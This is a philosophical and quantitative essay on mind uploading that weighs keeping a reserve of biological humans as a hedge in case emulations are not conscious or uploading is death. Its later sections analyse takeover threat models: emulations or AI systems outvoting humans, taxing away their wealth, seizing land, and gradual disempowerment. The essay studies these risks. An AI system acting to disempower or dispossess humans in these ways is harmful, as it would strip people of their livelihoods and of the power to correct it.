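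Schwitzgebel is writing about AI in general, and the problem is narrower for emulations. An accurate emulation would reproduce the person's memory, self-monitoring and reasoning, so it would be conscious under any theory that required only these. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the physical material matters, and Schwitzgebel finds neither side convincing. He thinks those who say only living, self-maintaining systems can be conscious have not properly explained why. He also thinks it would be strange if only creatures with neurons like ours had experiences in a universe with about a trillion visible galaxies. But even if consciousness can arise in several materials, silicon may not be one of them.

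An emulation's speed might also affect whether it is conscious. Agar notes that the unconscious processing we use to catch a ball is much faster than conscious thought, and he wonders whether there is a speed above which nothing can be conscious. If so, an emulation that thought a million times faster than a person would have no experiences. Engineers could slow it down, but only if they knew that speed was the problem.

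The history of the subject gives little reason to expect that waiting would settle the question. Agar observes that modern physicists treat ancient Greek physics as a curiosity, while philosophers still take ancient Greek answers about the mind seriously. Much cleverer beings might solve the problem, but people will have to decide about uploading before they become that clever. Schwitzgebel expects uncertainty to remain justified for decades after the first disputed machines appear. A reserve of biological humans that lasted for centuries would allow more time to find an answer, so q need not be zero, but none of the experiments proposed so far should convince both sides.

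### Whether the same person woke up

Even with a complete theory of consciousness, we would not know whether people survive uploading. Researchers could establish that a woman's emulation was conscious, but its program and reports would be the same whether she had survived or a new person with her memories had replaced her.

Even the woman herself would not find out whether she survived. If she died, she learned nothing, and if she survived, she has no evidence that a perfect replacement would lack. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider counts the nature of the person among the classic philosophical problems that have no easy solution. A new argument might change people's minds about it, but it is hard to see how an observation could.

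This lowers the value of waiting. Suppose the official's 20 percent doubt is split evenly between whether emulations are conscious and whether they are the people who uploaded. If research has a 10 percent chance of settling the first question and no chance of settling the second, waiting helps only if research shows that emulations are unconscious. The value of waiting then falls from 2 percent of a biological life to 1 percent.

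### When opinion settles first

Society may reach a verdict before researchers have an answer. Schneider warns in *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* that AI development will continue whether or not philosophers and scientists agree. Schwitzgebel expects people to choose whichever theory suits them while the evidence remains weak. Someone in love with an AI companion will want to believe that it is conscious, and a company that uses AI systems as tools may prefer to believe that they are not. Funders will tend to support scientists whose views suit them. Eventually the public might agree about which machines are conscious, through negotiation, cultural change or a decree from authorities it trusts. Schwitzgebel calls this the "social semi-solution" because it would end the dispute, and people would look back and think they knew the answer, but the scientific question would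 remain unanswered.

He accepts that science might win instead, as it did for Copernicus and Darwin. But overcoming the strong resistance to their ideas took a long time and overwhelming evidence. Emulations could be even harder to doubt than AI companions. If a man's uploaded mother remembers his first day at school and talks to him on the phone every Sunday, he is unlikely to doubt that she survived.

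A society that accepts digital people early might therefore find it hard to change its mind. Once they were relatives, colleagues and voters, anyone who argued that they had no experiences would be asking the public to give up on people it loved, and the digital people would object too. Companies would keep making whatever kind of emulation their customers had already accepted. If the cheapest convincing kind were unconscious, there would be little demand for any other, and most of the future population might experience nothing. The opposite mistake could also become permanent if firms that owned emulations profited from the belief that emulations felt nothing. Nobody knows how strong either effect would be, but both would make the mistake harder to correct over time.

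Waiting helps only if people find the evidence and act on it. If there were a 10 percent chance of finding it but the public would ignore an unwelcome result half the time, the value of waiting would again fall from 2 percent of a biological life to 1 percent. People might also mistake agreement for evidence. If everyone came to accept uploading whether or not people survived it, those who had waited would upload more confidently without knowing any more about whether they would survive.

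Schwitzgebel recommends that we avoid making machines whose consciousness is in doubt, and build only those that no viable theory counts as meaningfully conscious or, if it ever becomes possible, those that every viable theory counts as conscious. This is reasonable advice for engineers who can choose between designs. But an emulation has to copy a human brain closely, and its consciousness will be in doubt for as long as theorists disagree about whether consciousness depends on what a brain is made of. Following the advice would mean banning uploading indefinitely, even for the dying.

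### Whether the reserve could be a fair judge

The reserve's members would not be neutral about whether uploading is death, even though they would not have staked their lives on an answer. Many would have stayed biological because they doubted that uploading was survival, and they would raise their children among other doubters. They might also inherit property that emulations had kept if a court ruled that uploading was death. Some would have reasons to hope for the opposite verdict. A woman with a failing heart would want to believe that uploading could save her, and parents would want to believe that their uploaded children were still alive. Emulations would have the most at stake, because they could lose their names, their property and perhaps their legal standing if uploading were ruled to be death.

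Biological and emulated researchers would both have a stake in the answer, but they could still test it fairly if they agreed before an experiment what each possible result would show. The reserve would need scientists who could follow the work, and enough political influence for anyone to listen to them. Such tests would work only where the two sides predicted different results. On personal identity they would predict the same ones, so the reserve would have no better evidence than anyone else. But if a later generation found a convincing argument that uploading is death, members of the reserve could still refuse to upload.

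## What keeping a biological population costs

By some estimates, a reserve population might need about a hundred people to avoid dying out, or about a hundred million to keep making aircraft, medicines and computers. Most of the hedge's other drawbacks grow with the size of the reserve, including the use of energy that could have run emulations and the deaths that uploading might have prevented.

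### The smallest population that could sustain itself

Geneticists worry mainly about inbreeding. In a small, closed population everyone is soon related, so more children inherit the same harmful gene from both parents. How quickly this happens depends on the effective population size, N, which is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. After t generations, the share of the original variety that remains is

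(1 − 1/(2N))^t.

A population with an effective size of 50 keeps about 95 percent of its genetic diversity over five generations, which conservationists long considered safe. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, estimate that this loss would reduce the fitness (survival and reproduction) of wild animals by 26 percent on average. They recommend an effective size of at least 100 for five generations, and at least 1,000 for a population that has to keep adapting indefinitely. Other geneticists still defend the older long-term figure of 500. Because many individuals leave few offspring or none, the effective size is typically a tenth to a fifth of the actual one, so an effective size of 1,000 means 5,000 to 10,000 individuals. People with medical care could probably manage with fewer, since inbreeding does more damage in harsh conditions.

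Other estimates come from studies of starships that would carry crews for generations. The anthropologist John Moore based his crews on hunter-gatherer bands and concluded that 80 to 150 people would be enough for a voyage of a few centuries. Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, used population genetics, allowed for at least one severe catastrophe in 150 years, and estimated that 14,000 to 44,000 people would be needed, with 40,000 as the safe choice. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage 100 times for each starting crew size, and every voyage that began with 98 people succeeded. They call this a lower limit because their program leaves out mutation, natural selection and random genetic drift.

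*World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviews these estimates and traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how people live. Small hunter-gatherer bands survived partly because they could find partners in neighbouring bands and walk away from a local disaster, neither of which a starship crew can do. A reserve population on Earth could at least move elsewhere, and people who uploaded could leave frozen eggs and sperm behind, so Smith's 40,000 should be more than enough genetically.

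People in the smallest populations would also have much less freedom over having children. In Marin and Beluffi's successful simulations, somebody checks the ship's population every year and stops new pregnancies once it reaches 90 percent of capacity. Women may conceive only between the ages of 32 and 40, and never with a relative. When the simulations instead allowed each woman a fixed average of two children, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years, because two births per woman don't quite make up for people who are infertile or die young. A reserve of several million could leave these decisions to couples if enough of them wanted children.

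### Keeping an industrial civilization going

In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, Salotti (2020) estimated the minimum population from working hours rather than genetics. Settlers on Mars would have to grow food, maintain their air supply, smelt iron and bring up children, and many of these tasks take less time per person when more people share the results. He calculates that 110 settlers would have just enough hours to do all the necessary work. He calls this a rough estimate, and it applies to a society that keeps as few industries as it can.

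The science fiction writer Charles Stross, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010), estimated that maintaining our current technology would take between 100 million and a billion people. Civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. Even a field that employs only 500 people has to train about twenty newcomers a year, which requires teachers and some allowance for dropouts. In a longer extract in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Stross compares an airliner with an early nineteenth-century sailing ship, whose crew could repair every significant part with the tools and skills on board.

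The economist John Quiggin (2025), in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, points out that the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy required in the second half of the twentieth century, and that their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980. His other estimate, based on the United States and the foreign workers who supply it, is about 600 million. These estimates are rough, and automation would lower all of them. One theory is that small, isolated populations also tend to lose complicated skills, because too few people learn each one well. Anthropologists call this the Tasmania effect, after the island whose people are said to have lost many of their tools once the sea cut them off. Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, notes that the case for it seems to rest more on modelling than on evidence.

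If Stross's lower figure is about right, the imaginary country of ten million could not keep modern industry going alone even if nobody uploaded, so the reserve would have to be international. A reserve of a hundred million people would be 1.2 percent of the present world population, and one of a billion would be 12 percent. By the earlier calculation, the smaller reserve would be worthwhile if humanity's continuation were worth more than about 0.13 times the lives of everyone now alive, and the larger if it were worth more than about 1.3 times.

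A smaller reserve could eventually recover. Forty thousand people whose numbers grew by 1 percent a year would reach 100 million in just under eight centuries, though they would probably lose most of modern medicine along the way. They might keep it if the emulations' economy was still running. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* that unconscious copies of people would still be enormously productive, so a discovery that uploading is death would not by itself shut down that economy. The reserve needs 100 million people only if it must be able to manage without emulations.

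### Land, sunlight and heat

At the world's present average population density, 100 million people would occupy an area slightly smaller than Mexico. The cost of setting aside this land, or the whole planet, depends on where emulations live.

Suppose they have spread through the solar system and use all the sunlight they can collect. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The share it intercepts is therefore

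R² / (4d²) = (6.37 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. He is writing about AI systems that care nothing for humans, and argues that a rich man doesn't hand over $77 just because he can easily afford to. The comparison still shows how little a willing civilization would give up.

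Emulations would give up far more by keeping a biological population if they wanted to use the Sun's mass. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that building computers requires mass. A civilization that wanted to take the Sun apart would have to leave most of this material unused to keep Earth lit, or light the planet artificially.

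If emulations live only on Earth, they compete with the reserve for a planet that can get rid of only so much heat. Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple approximation for the resulting warming:

ΔT / T ≈ Q / ((1 − A) × S).

Here T is Earth's surface temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (0.3) and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square metre). Waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible compared with the greenhouse effect. One degree of warming would take about 3.3 watts per square metre, or 82 times as much energy as the world uses today. An economy whose energy use grew by 1 percent a year would reach that level in about 440 years, and one that grew by 10 percent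 would reach it in 46 years. Solar panels add less heat than nuclear reactors, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land.

The number of emulations that one degree would allow is extremely uncertain. In the Extropy article, Hanson imagined nanomechanical computers that could run a brain at 260 times human speed on 16 watts. If power is proportional to speed, an emulation at human speed would need 0.06 watts. Karnofsky cites an estimate that matching a brain's behaviour takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, with a high-end figure of 10²². The lower two rows of the table assume 1,000 watts for every 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly what present hardware needs. The table assumes that a biological person uses 2,600 watts, the current world average for all purposes.

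| Assumption | Power per emulation | Emulations per biological person's energy | Emulations for one degree of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's hardware | 0.06 watts | 42,000 | 27 quadrillion |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second | 1,000 watts | 2.6 | 1.7 trillion |
| 10²² operations a second | 10 billion watts | One for every 3.8 million people | 170,000 |

On the first assumption, each person in the reserve uses energy that could support a city of emulations. On the last, biological humans use far less energy than emulations, so a civilization short of energy would have good reason to keep them.

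The reserve may limit emulations more through the climate it needs than through the resources it consumes. Biological humans need a mild climate, and emulations might not. If emulations could tolerate ten degrees of warming instead of one, they could use about ten times as much energy, so keeping warming to one degree would rule out about nine-tenths of the emulations Earth could otherwise run. Emulations could avoid this limit by moving to space. In the interview notes titled *Charles Stross*, Stross judges that settling space looks extremely hard for biological humans but feasible for uploads. That difference is a good argument for giving Earth to the reserve.

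### Deaths that uploading might have prevented

If uploading is survival, people in the reserve who die biologically could have gone on living as emulations. In a stable population of 100 million with a life expectancy of eighty, 1.25 million people die each year.

Most of these deaths would do nothing for the hedge, because people who have raised children and passed on their skills can upload in old age without making humanity less safe. The remaining deaths would be sudden ones, such as those from accidents and strokes, and the deaths of people who refuse to upload because they believe it would kill them. Such refusals could be common in a population that attracts doubters. In the running example, someone who refuses to upload at the end of a full biological life loses a life worth four biological ones if uploading is survival, and nothing if it is death.

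Medicine is an exception, because to keep its surgeons in practice, the reserve might have to offer ordinary treatment first and uploading only if the treatment failed. Some patients would die in surgery, and if uploading is survival, uploading them instead would have saved them.

In his *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky expects that if emulations and biological humans stayed on good terms, rapid progress would give biological humans nearly unlimited medicine, including a cure for ageing. If one person in a thousand then died each year from other causes, the reserve would lose 100,000 people a year instead of 1.25 million. Emulations would still be safer. In Hanson's account, they would keep backups, so an emulation destroyed in an accident would lose only its experiences since its last backup.

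### Children born into the reserve

A lasting population needs children, who won't have agreed to belong to it. If 1.25 million people die each year, the reserve needs about as many births to stay the same size. Within a century, almost everyone in it would have been born after the hedge began.

No child chooses where to be born, so the lack of choice alone can't be a grievance. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* also raises a difficulty, which he called the non-identity problem, for the claim that the reserve harms these children by bringing them into existence. Most of them would never have been born without the reserve, so if their lives are worth living, they are not worse off than they would otherwise have been. This doesn't excuse how the reserve treats them afterwards. Someone who grows up there and is forbidden to upload at thirty has a good complaint, because she could have existed without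 the ban.

There is also a strong case for raising children biologically, whatever their parents believe, because destructive uploading can't be reversed and a child who keeps a body can still upload later. In Karnofsky's scenario for a well-regulated society, only people aged eighteen or over may be copied at first. An age limit like this lets people decide for themselves once they are adults.

But the limit would be cruel if it had no exceptions. Suppose an eight-year-old has a few weeks to live. Agar and Gäb accept uploading for a dying adult, and their reasoning applies even more strongly to her, since she has an entire life to gain. Her parents would have to decide for her, as parents already do about dangerous operations.

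Children who reached adulthood would need more than a legal right to leave. If everyone they loved believed that uploading was suicide, few would consider it seriously. The reserve could require schools to teach the arguments on both sides and let young people talk to emulations. Some people who would otherwise have stayed would then leave, so a government worried about a shrinking population might be tempted to drop those lessons.

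### When too few people stay

A government that promises people they may upload whenever they like can't also guarantee that the reserve will never fall below a certain size, because too few people may want to stay.

Many people might volunteer to stay biological. One commenter in the forum discussion of *on eating the sun* expects that under any halfway democratic government most people would want to live on Earth in their physical bodies, and that many would want children. Others would stay because they doubt they would survive uploading. If people's credences that they would survive are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an emulated life is worth four biological ones, everyone with a credence below 0.25 would stay without being paid. That is far more than the 1.2 percent needed for a reserve of 100 million. If an emulated life were worth a hundred biological ones, only 1 percent would stay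 unpaid. To reach 1.2 percent, the payment would have to be worth about a fifth of a biological life to the most reluctant of those who stay.

Payment works much less well if almost everyone is confident that uploading is survival. When the most doubtful person has a credence of 0.8, they lose 2.2 biological lives in expectation by staying for good, even if an emulated life is worth only four biological ones. A government probably could not offer anything worth that much. Money would also attract the poor first, so if uploading is survival, the reserve would consist largely of people who accepted an avoidable death because they needed the income.

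A government could ask people to stay for a fixed term, which is a much smaller request. Take a thirty-year-old with a credence of 0.8 who agrees to wait until sixty. If she has a 5 percent chance of dying suddenly in the meantime, she loses 5 percent of an upload worth 3.2 to her, or 0.16 of a biological life. In exchange she keeps thirty of her fifty remaining biological years, worth 0.6. On these figures she needs no payment, provided the emulated life will be just as good when she uploads. She may still need one if her friends have already uploaded or she is in constant pain.

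Some people would still want to upload early. The government could make them wait for a replacement, or choose some citizens by lottery and require them to stay biological until sixty. Neither policy forces anyone to upload, so both satisfy the first of the four conditions for a useful reserve. But uploading is hardly voluntary if the state can refuse permission for thirty years. Unless the dying were exempt, the state would be condemning some people to death to keep the reserve at its target size. Even with that exemption, the burden would resemble a very long period of military service.

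A biological population will also shrink if the people who stay have too few children. Quiggin cites projections in which likely falls in fertility halve the world's population every century after 2100. A reserve of 100 million following the same path would fall to 50 million in a century, even if nobody left. *Mars Colonization* discusses a similar problem for a settlement on another planet, which could survive only if the early settlers had enough children. A government can help parents with money, housing and childcare. If it went further and treated childbirth as a duty, the burden of maintaining the guarantee would fall mostly on women.

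A smaller minimum population therefore takes less compulsion to maintain. A government that starts with 200 million willing members and needs 100 million can tolerate decades of departures and low birth rates while it tries to make staying more attractive. If it starts with exactly 100 million, any departure not offset by a birth puts it below the minimum.

### Using people as insurance

One might object that the hedge uses the reserve's members as insurance for everyone else. They stay mortal in case uploading has gone wrong, while the others upload and may live far better lives. Kantian philosophers hold that we must never treat people merely as a means to our own ends, and this arrangement looks like a clear violation of that principle.

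One reply is that people who want to stay lose nothing by being useful. A farmer who loves his valley and would refuse to upload anyway is not wronged when his refusal also protects humanity. If the government pays for his roads and hospital for that reason, he is better off than if nobody needed him.

This is convincing for the farmer, but it doesn't apply to anyone whom the government keeps by quota or lottery, and it applies only weakly to someone who stayed for the money. Even the farmer could be wronged if his choice depended on what others told him. Officials who think people have an 80 percent chance of surviving uploading must believe that he is probably making a fatal mistake, yet they have a reason to be glad that he stays biological. They resemble doctors who think a treatment probably works but are relieved when some patients refuse it, because the refusals supply a comparison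 group. Such doctors may do nothing wrong as long as they tell the patients everything they know. If the officials played down good evidence that people survive uploading, they would be using the farmer as the objection describes.

### Who bears the loss

If 8.1 billion people upload, 100 million stay, and uploading is death, the hedge saves only those who stayed and their descendants. The 8.1 billion are as dead as if everybody had uploaded. The reserve therefore gives no reassurance to a person deciding whether to upload, unless they worry more about humanity's future than their own. It could even make people careless. An official who would never have let the whole world take a 20 percent risk of extinction might let almost everyone take a 20 percent risk of dying because the policy is described as insurance.

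If uploading is survival, the people lost are members of the reserve who refuse to upload or die before they can. At 1.25 million deaths a year, the reserve would take nearly 6,500 years to lose as many people as the world would lose if uploading is death. But most of those deaths would be of people born long after the reserve began. The adults who first chose between uploading and staying would at least have acted on their own beliefs, while later generations would inherit a choice shaped by others.

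Emulations would probably pay for the land and energy in either case. Hanson suggested taxing them to compensate people who lost out, but added that such a tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately. A reserve of landowners supported by billions of emulations on subsistence wages would be hard to defend if those emulations were conscious, though the tax would not harm them if they were not.

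## Whether the arrangement would last

A reserve population could disappear even if it was large, willing and well protected at the start. Its members might leave one by one until too few remained, or emulations might stop honouring the terms that protected it. A convincing argument that uploading is death might take centuries to appear, so a hedge that failed within a few generations would give little insurance.

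### How fast a population drains away

Suppose departures and deaths together exceed births by the same share of the population, r, every year. The number of years the population takes to fall from N₀ to N is

t = ln(N₀ / N) / r.

The table applies this to a world of 8 billion people.

| Net loss each year | Years until 100 million remain | Years until 10,000 remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 880 | 2,700 |
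| 2% | 220 | 680 |
| 5% | 90 | 270 |

Stross's lower estimate is that modern industry needs about 100 million people. If the reserve shrank by 2 percent a year, it would fall below that number after about two centuries and could no longer manage without emulations. It would take more than four further centuries to fall to 10,000. Few people would notice the decline from one year to the next, since a town of 5,000 would lose only a hundred people a year.

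The rate would not stay constant. People who upload in old age barely affect it. Young people who fall seriously ill affect it more, and their number could grow if companies stopped developing medicines for a shrinking market of biological humans. Falling status would also lead people to upload. If emulations did most of the science and held most of the important offices, an ambitious twenty-year-old would have to upload to compete with them.

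People would also follow their friends and relatives into uploading. For Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?*, the journalist Hillary Rosner asked a couple with two young daughters whether they would upload. The husband, a medical researcher, said yes without hesitating. His wife said no, because she regarded death as part of life. If he uploaded, she and their daughters would have a strong reason to follow him.

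If 1 percent of the remaining biological humans uploaded each year, a population of 8 billion would take about 440 years to fall to 100 million. If the rate instead started at 1 percent and rose in proportion to the share of people who had already uploaded, approaching 9 percent when almost everyone had done so, the fall would take 73 years.

Departures also slow later departures, because the people keenest to upload go first and those who remain are increasingly people who don't want to. If 5 percent of the 8 billion would refuse under any circumstances, 400 million would be left when everyone else had gone. But their children would choose for themselves, so the reserve's future would depend on how many children people had and how many of them stayed.

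### Evidence from the Amish

For generations, the Amish have kept most of their children in the community while living beside a richer society. These traditional Christian communities in North America do without cars, the internet and higher education. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), their population grew from about 318,000 in 2017 to 421,000 in 2026, and it doubles roughly every twenty years. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* lists 200 congregations in 1951 and 3,115 in 2025.

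In at least one Amish settlement, fewer people left even as the community came to depend more on outside employers. In *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, Greksa and Korbin (2002) used a 1993 directory to trace adult children from the Geauga settlement in Ohio. About 30 percent of the oldest group, born from 1928, had left the church, but only about 5 percent of the youngest, born up to 1967. Some of the youngest may have left later, since they were still in their twenties. Most of the settlement's men were by then working for wages instead of farming. Between 14 and 20 percent of the adult children had moved to another Amish settlement, which may have kept some of them in the church. A reserve of many different communities could offer its members a similar choice.

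If we ignore early deaths, a population replaces itself when the number of children per couple, multiplied by the share who stay, equals two. At 85 percent retention, couples need 2.35 children. If they have only two, each generation is 15 percent smaller than the last, a loss of about 0.5 percent a year. If they have five, three can leave and the population still holds steady. Bostrom (2009) cites the Hutterites, a related religious group that kept growing despite many defections because the average woman had nine children.

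The comparison with the Amish has limits. Staying Amish doesn't shorten people's lives. In an interview published by Penn State, a researcher puts Amish life expectancy at 81.2 years, slightly above the American average. A member of the reserve, however, would be turning down a chance of living for centuries. People who leave the Amish also tend to settle nearby and could in principle return, but nobody can return from destructive uploading. That might make cautious people slower to leave the reserve, though every departure would be permanent. The reserve also couldn't count on newcomers to replace those who left, since only 154 outsiders joined the Amish in the previous seventy or eighty years.

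Some of what keeps the Amish together would be unacceptable or self-defeating in a reserve. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* explains that church and family cut off communication with baptized members who leave. The 85 percent figure counts young people who decide to join, and the penalty does not apply to them until they do, but it may discourage them from leaving later. A reserve that treated uploading as a free choice could not punish people this way. *Amish fertility in the United States* notes that the Amish use modern health care but avoid smartphones and education beyond school. If limited schooling helps keep their children in the community, a reserve could not copy it, because the reserve would have to train its own doctors and engineers.

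The Amish show that a minority with strong convictions can resist comfort and convenience, but not that it could resist an offer of much longer life. Their 85 percent retention rate is probably closer to the best case for a voluntary reserve than to the likely one. The Amish also live under a government that protects their farms. The reserve would need emulations to give it the same protection, and they might have more use for the land.

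### Wages, capital and land

Biological humans would soon find it hard to earn a living beside emulations. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a population of emulations could double in days. A thousand emulations that doubled every week would outnumber 8 billion people within 23 weeks, if they could get enough computers. In the Extropy article, Hanson explains that a lender might buy the hardware for a new copy, which would repay the loan from its wages. Hanson predicted that wages would fall, and they could end up close to the cost of running an emulation, which may be far too little to feed and house a person. He expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies, but this would only delay the problem.

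Most biological humans would then live on what they owned or what others gave them. Suppose investments return 10 percent a year, and biological owners spend 3 percent of their wealth annually while emulations spend 1 percent. After a century the biological owners would be about 1,100 times as rich as when they started, but their wealth relative to the emulations' would have fallen by 86 percent.

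Bostrom distinguishes two ways one group can outcompete another. It can take the other group's resources until that group dies out, or it can grow so much faster that the other group, though no smaller than before, becomes a tiny share of the population. The hedge can still work in the second case, because the reserve doesn't need a large share of the world's wealth. But a falling share can still leave people short of things in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rose as fast as the emulations' wealth, a woman who sold her farm at the start and invested the money could buy back less than a seventh of it a century later, despite being a thousand times richer. People who kept the land they lived on would be much safer, provided that emulations respected their ownership.

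### Whether emulations would respect property

Hanson argues that the arrangement would last, using the example of short people who consider killing all the tall people tonight. They could probably do it if they coordinated, but they know that blond people might be the victims next week, and nobody could say where it would end. Emulations who seized biological humans' property would face a similar danger, because they would borrow, lend and sign contracts through the same banks and courts as humans. An emulation who saw those courts cancel debts to humans would have reason to worry about the money that other emulations owed her.

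This argument is strongest when people who take others' property might later lose their own the same way. Emulations could target only people with biological bodies, which is a clear line, and no emulation would ever need to become biological again. They wouldn't have to break any contracts either, because a legislature with an emulated majority could tax the incomes of people who lived on investments. In the example above, an extra annual tax of 7 percent of their wealth would stop the biological owners' fortunes from growing, and a tax of 10 percent would shrink them by 95 percent within a century. The reviewer of *The Age of Em* in Scientific American predicts that very clever emulations would find some way to take all of biological humans' income. He doesn't say how, but taxation would be an easy way.

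The speed of emulations is another reason to doubt that the arrangement would last. If they ran at 1,000 times human speed, a calendar century would be 100,000 years for them, roughly twenty times as long as people have had writing. If they had a 1 percent chance of abandoning the arrangement in each of their own centuries, it would have about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a calendar century. For a 99 percent chance of lasting that long, the risk in each of their centuries would have to be about one in 100,000.

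That calculation may exaggerate the danger, because some temptations to break a promise would not speed up with thought. Mines, power stations and droughts would still run on calendar time. Biological humans would also seem to fast emulations to use few resources. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 2.7 years in a day, so its biological neighbours would seem to eat about one meal a year. Greed alone might give emulations little reason to break the promise, though over so many subjective years they could forget why they had made it.

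### Agar's doubt and Hughes's answer

Agar sees little chance of a stable social compact between emulations and biological humans. He accepts that Hughes's equal citizenship for all persons might work while the gap in power is moderate and fairly constant. But he objects that the gap would keep widening, because biological humans' powers would grow slowly or not at all while those of emulations would grow faster and faster. If the emulations' advantage doubled every decade, a settlement they made when twice as capable as humans would have to satisfy them ninety years later, when they were a thousand times as capable.

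Hughes and Agar are partly addressing different questions, because Hughes describes how a just society would treat its weaker members and Agar predicts whether society would stay just. The environmental ethicist Ronald Sandler told Scientific American that enhanced people would still be obliged to care about ordinary ones. Rosner found this hard to dispute but doubted that enhanced people would do so.

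Some evidence supports Hughes. Democracies already protect infants, severely disabled people and the very old, who could not defend themselves. But most voters have loved someone in one of these groups and expect to grow old themselves. The first emulations would have parents, children and old friends in the reserve. Long after those people had died, the emulations' copies might still remember them but know no one living there. Hughes's answer is therefore most convincing for the early decades, when the gap in power would also be smallest.

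Equal citizenship would not protect biological humans if copies could outvote them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030, become the main producers and consumers, and then outnumber human voters. Making all copies of a person share one vote would help, as would constitutional limits on the majority. Hughes told Rosner that anyone who wanted a dangerous power, such as control over other people's minds, should need training and a licence. Requiring a licence to copy oneself or run at high speed would slow the growth that worries Agar, but inspectors would have to enforce it against emulations who thought much faster than they did.

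### Losing influence without a fight

Biological humans could lose what protected them even if emulations never decided to break the compact. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about AI systems, but it applies to any workers who can replace humans cheaply. The paper points out that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and markets need people. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Governments that needed educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. If emulations did the work, paid the taxes and staffed the army, governments would lose that reason.

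Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people stay rich but lose their influence, and a severe one, in which others outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they cannot meet their basic needs. They also argue that fixing one institution can put more strain on another. A state that pays an income to people without work prevents poverty, but those people then depend entirely on a state that no longer depends on them. Someone who loses her savings will probably get by if she can still earn a wage, but a member of the reserve whose pension stopped might have no other way to buy food.

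Oil states provide evidence both for and against the arrangement lasting. Moravec cited the Gulf monarchies to show that a population can live comfortably on wealth produced by others. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, cites Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela to show that governments with such wealth neglect their people. Its claim that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty is untrue of Saudi Arabia, so Moravec is right that comfort is possible. But Gulf citizens control the army and the courts, and the foreign workers have no vote. If emulations had equal rights, they would be the majority, and the biological humans living on their work would depend on them.

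*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans would remain rich even if their labour became worthless, because they would own the capital, competition might push AI wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned above that. It considers it more likely that a few humans will end up with all the power than that humanity will lose it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on holding AI agents responsible, similarly argues that governments can tax AI income and that humans will still be able to vote and regulate.

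These replies are much less reassuring about emulations, because they assume that humans begin with nearly all the property and all the votes. People who uploaded would presumably keep both, so if 99 percent of the world uploaded, emulations would start with about 99 percent of the wealth and votes, even before anyone made a second copy. The remaining 1 percent could still live well on their own property, but they could not tax the emulations without the emulations' consent.

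Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that predictions of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. In the scenarios he criticizes, every change reinforces the trend and nobody organizes to stop it. He points out that people respond to new technology according to how they expect it to affect them, and that opposition can redirect it. An emulation transition would certainly meet opposition, and some emulations might join it to protect relatives in the reserve. But strikes, elections and revolts all depend on powers that biological humans would be losing, so resistance would be most likely to succeed early. Resistance might also go badly, because the reserve would be the weaker side in a conflict, and Jedlička warns that fear of what is coming could itself cause a serious one.

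Biological humans could still serve as a hedge after losing their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from the permanent disempowerment of people who remain numerous and prosperous. It defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A reserve of biological humans in this condition would keep humanity going, which is most of what the case for a small reserve requires. But it would do so only as long as emulations tolerated it, and if uploading turned out to be death, it could not take back the land and machines it needed to rebuild.

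### What selection would favour

Even if the first emulations were generous, their successors might not be. Copies inherit the original's values almost perfectly, so traits that get a person copied more often will spread. Hanson expected this process to favour people who were willing to work for little and who spent nothing on luxuries that didn't help them earn more. Keeping promises to biological humans could be one of those luxuries. Suppose keeping them slows an emulated family's growth by 1 percentage point a year, and 1 percent of emulations belong to families that refuse to keep them. Those families will be in the majority after about 460 years.

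The speed of this takeover depends on how much keeping the reserve slows the emulations' growth. If emulations had spread through the solar system, and leaving Earth alone slowed their growth by only one part in 2.2 billion a year, it would take about ten billion years. Selection alone would then be a negligible threat, but it would be a serious one if both populations shared the Earth and emulations had to limit their energy use to keep the climate mild.

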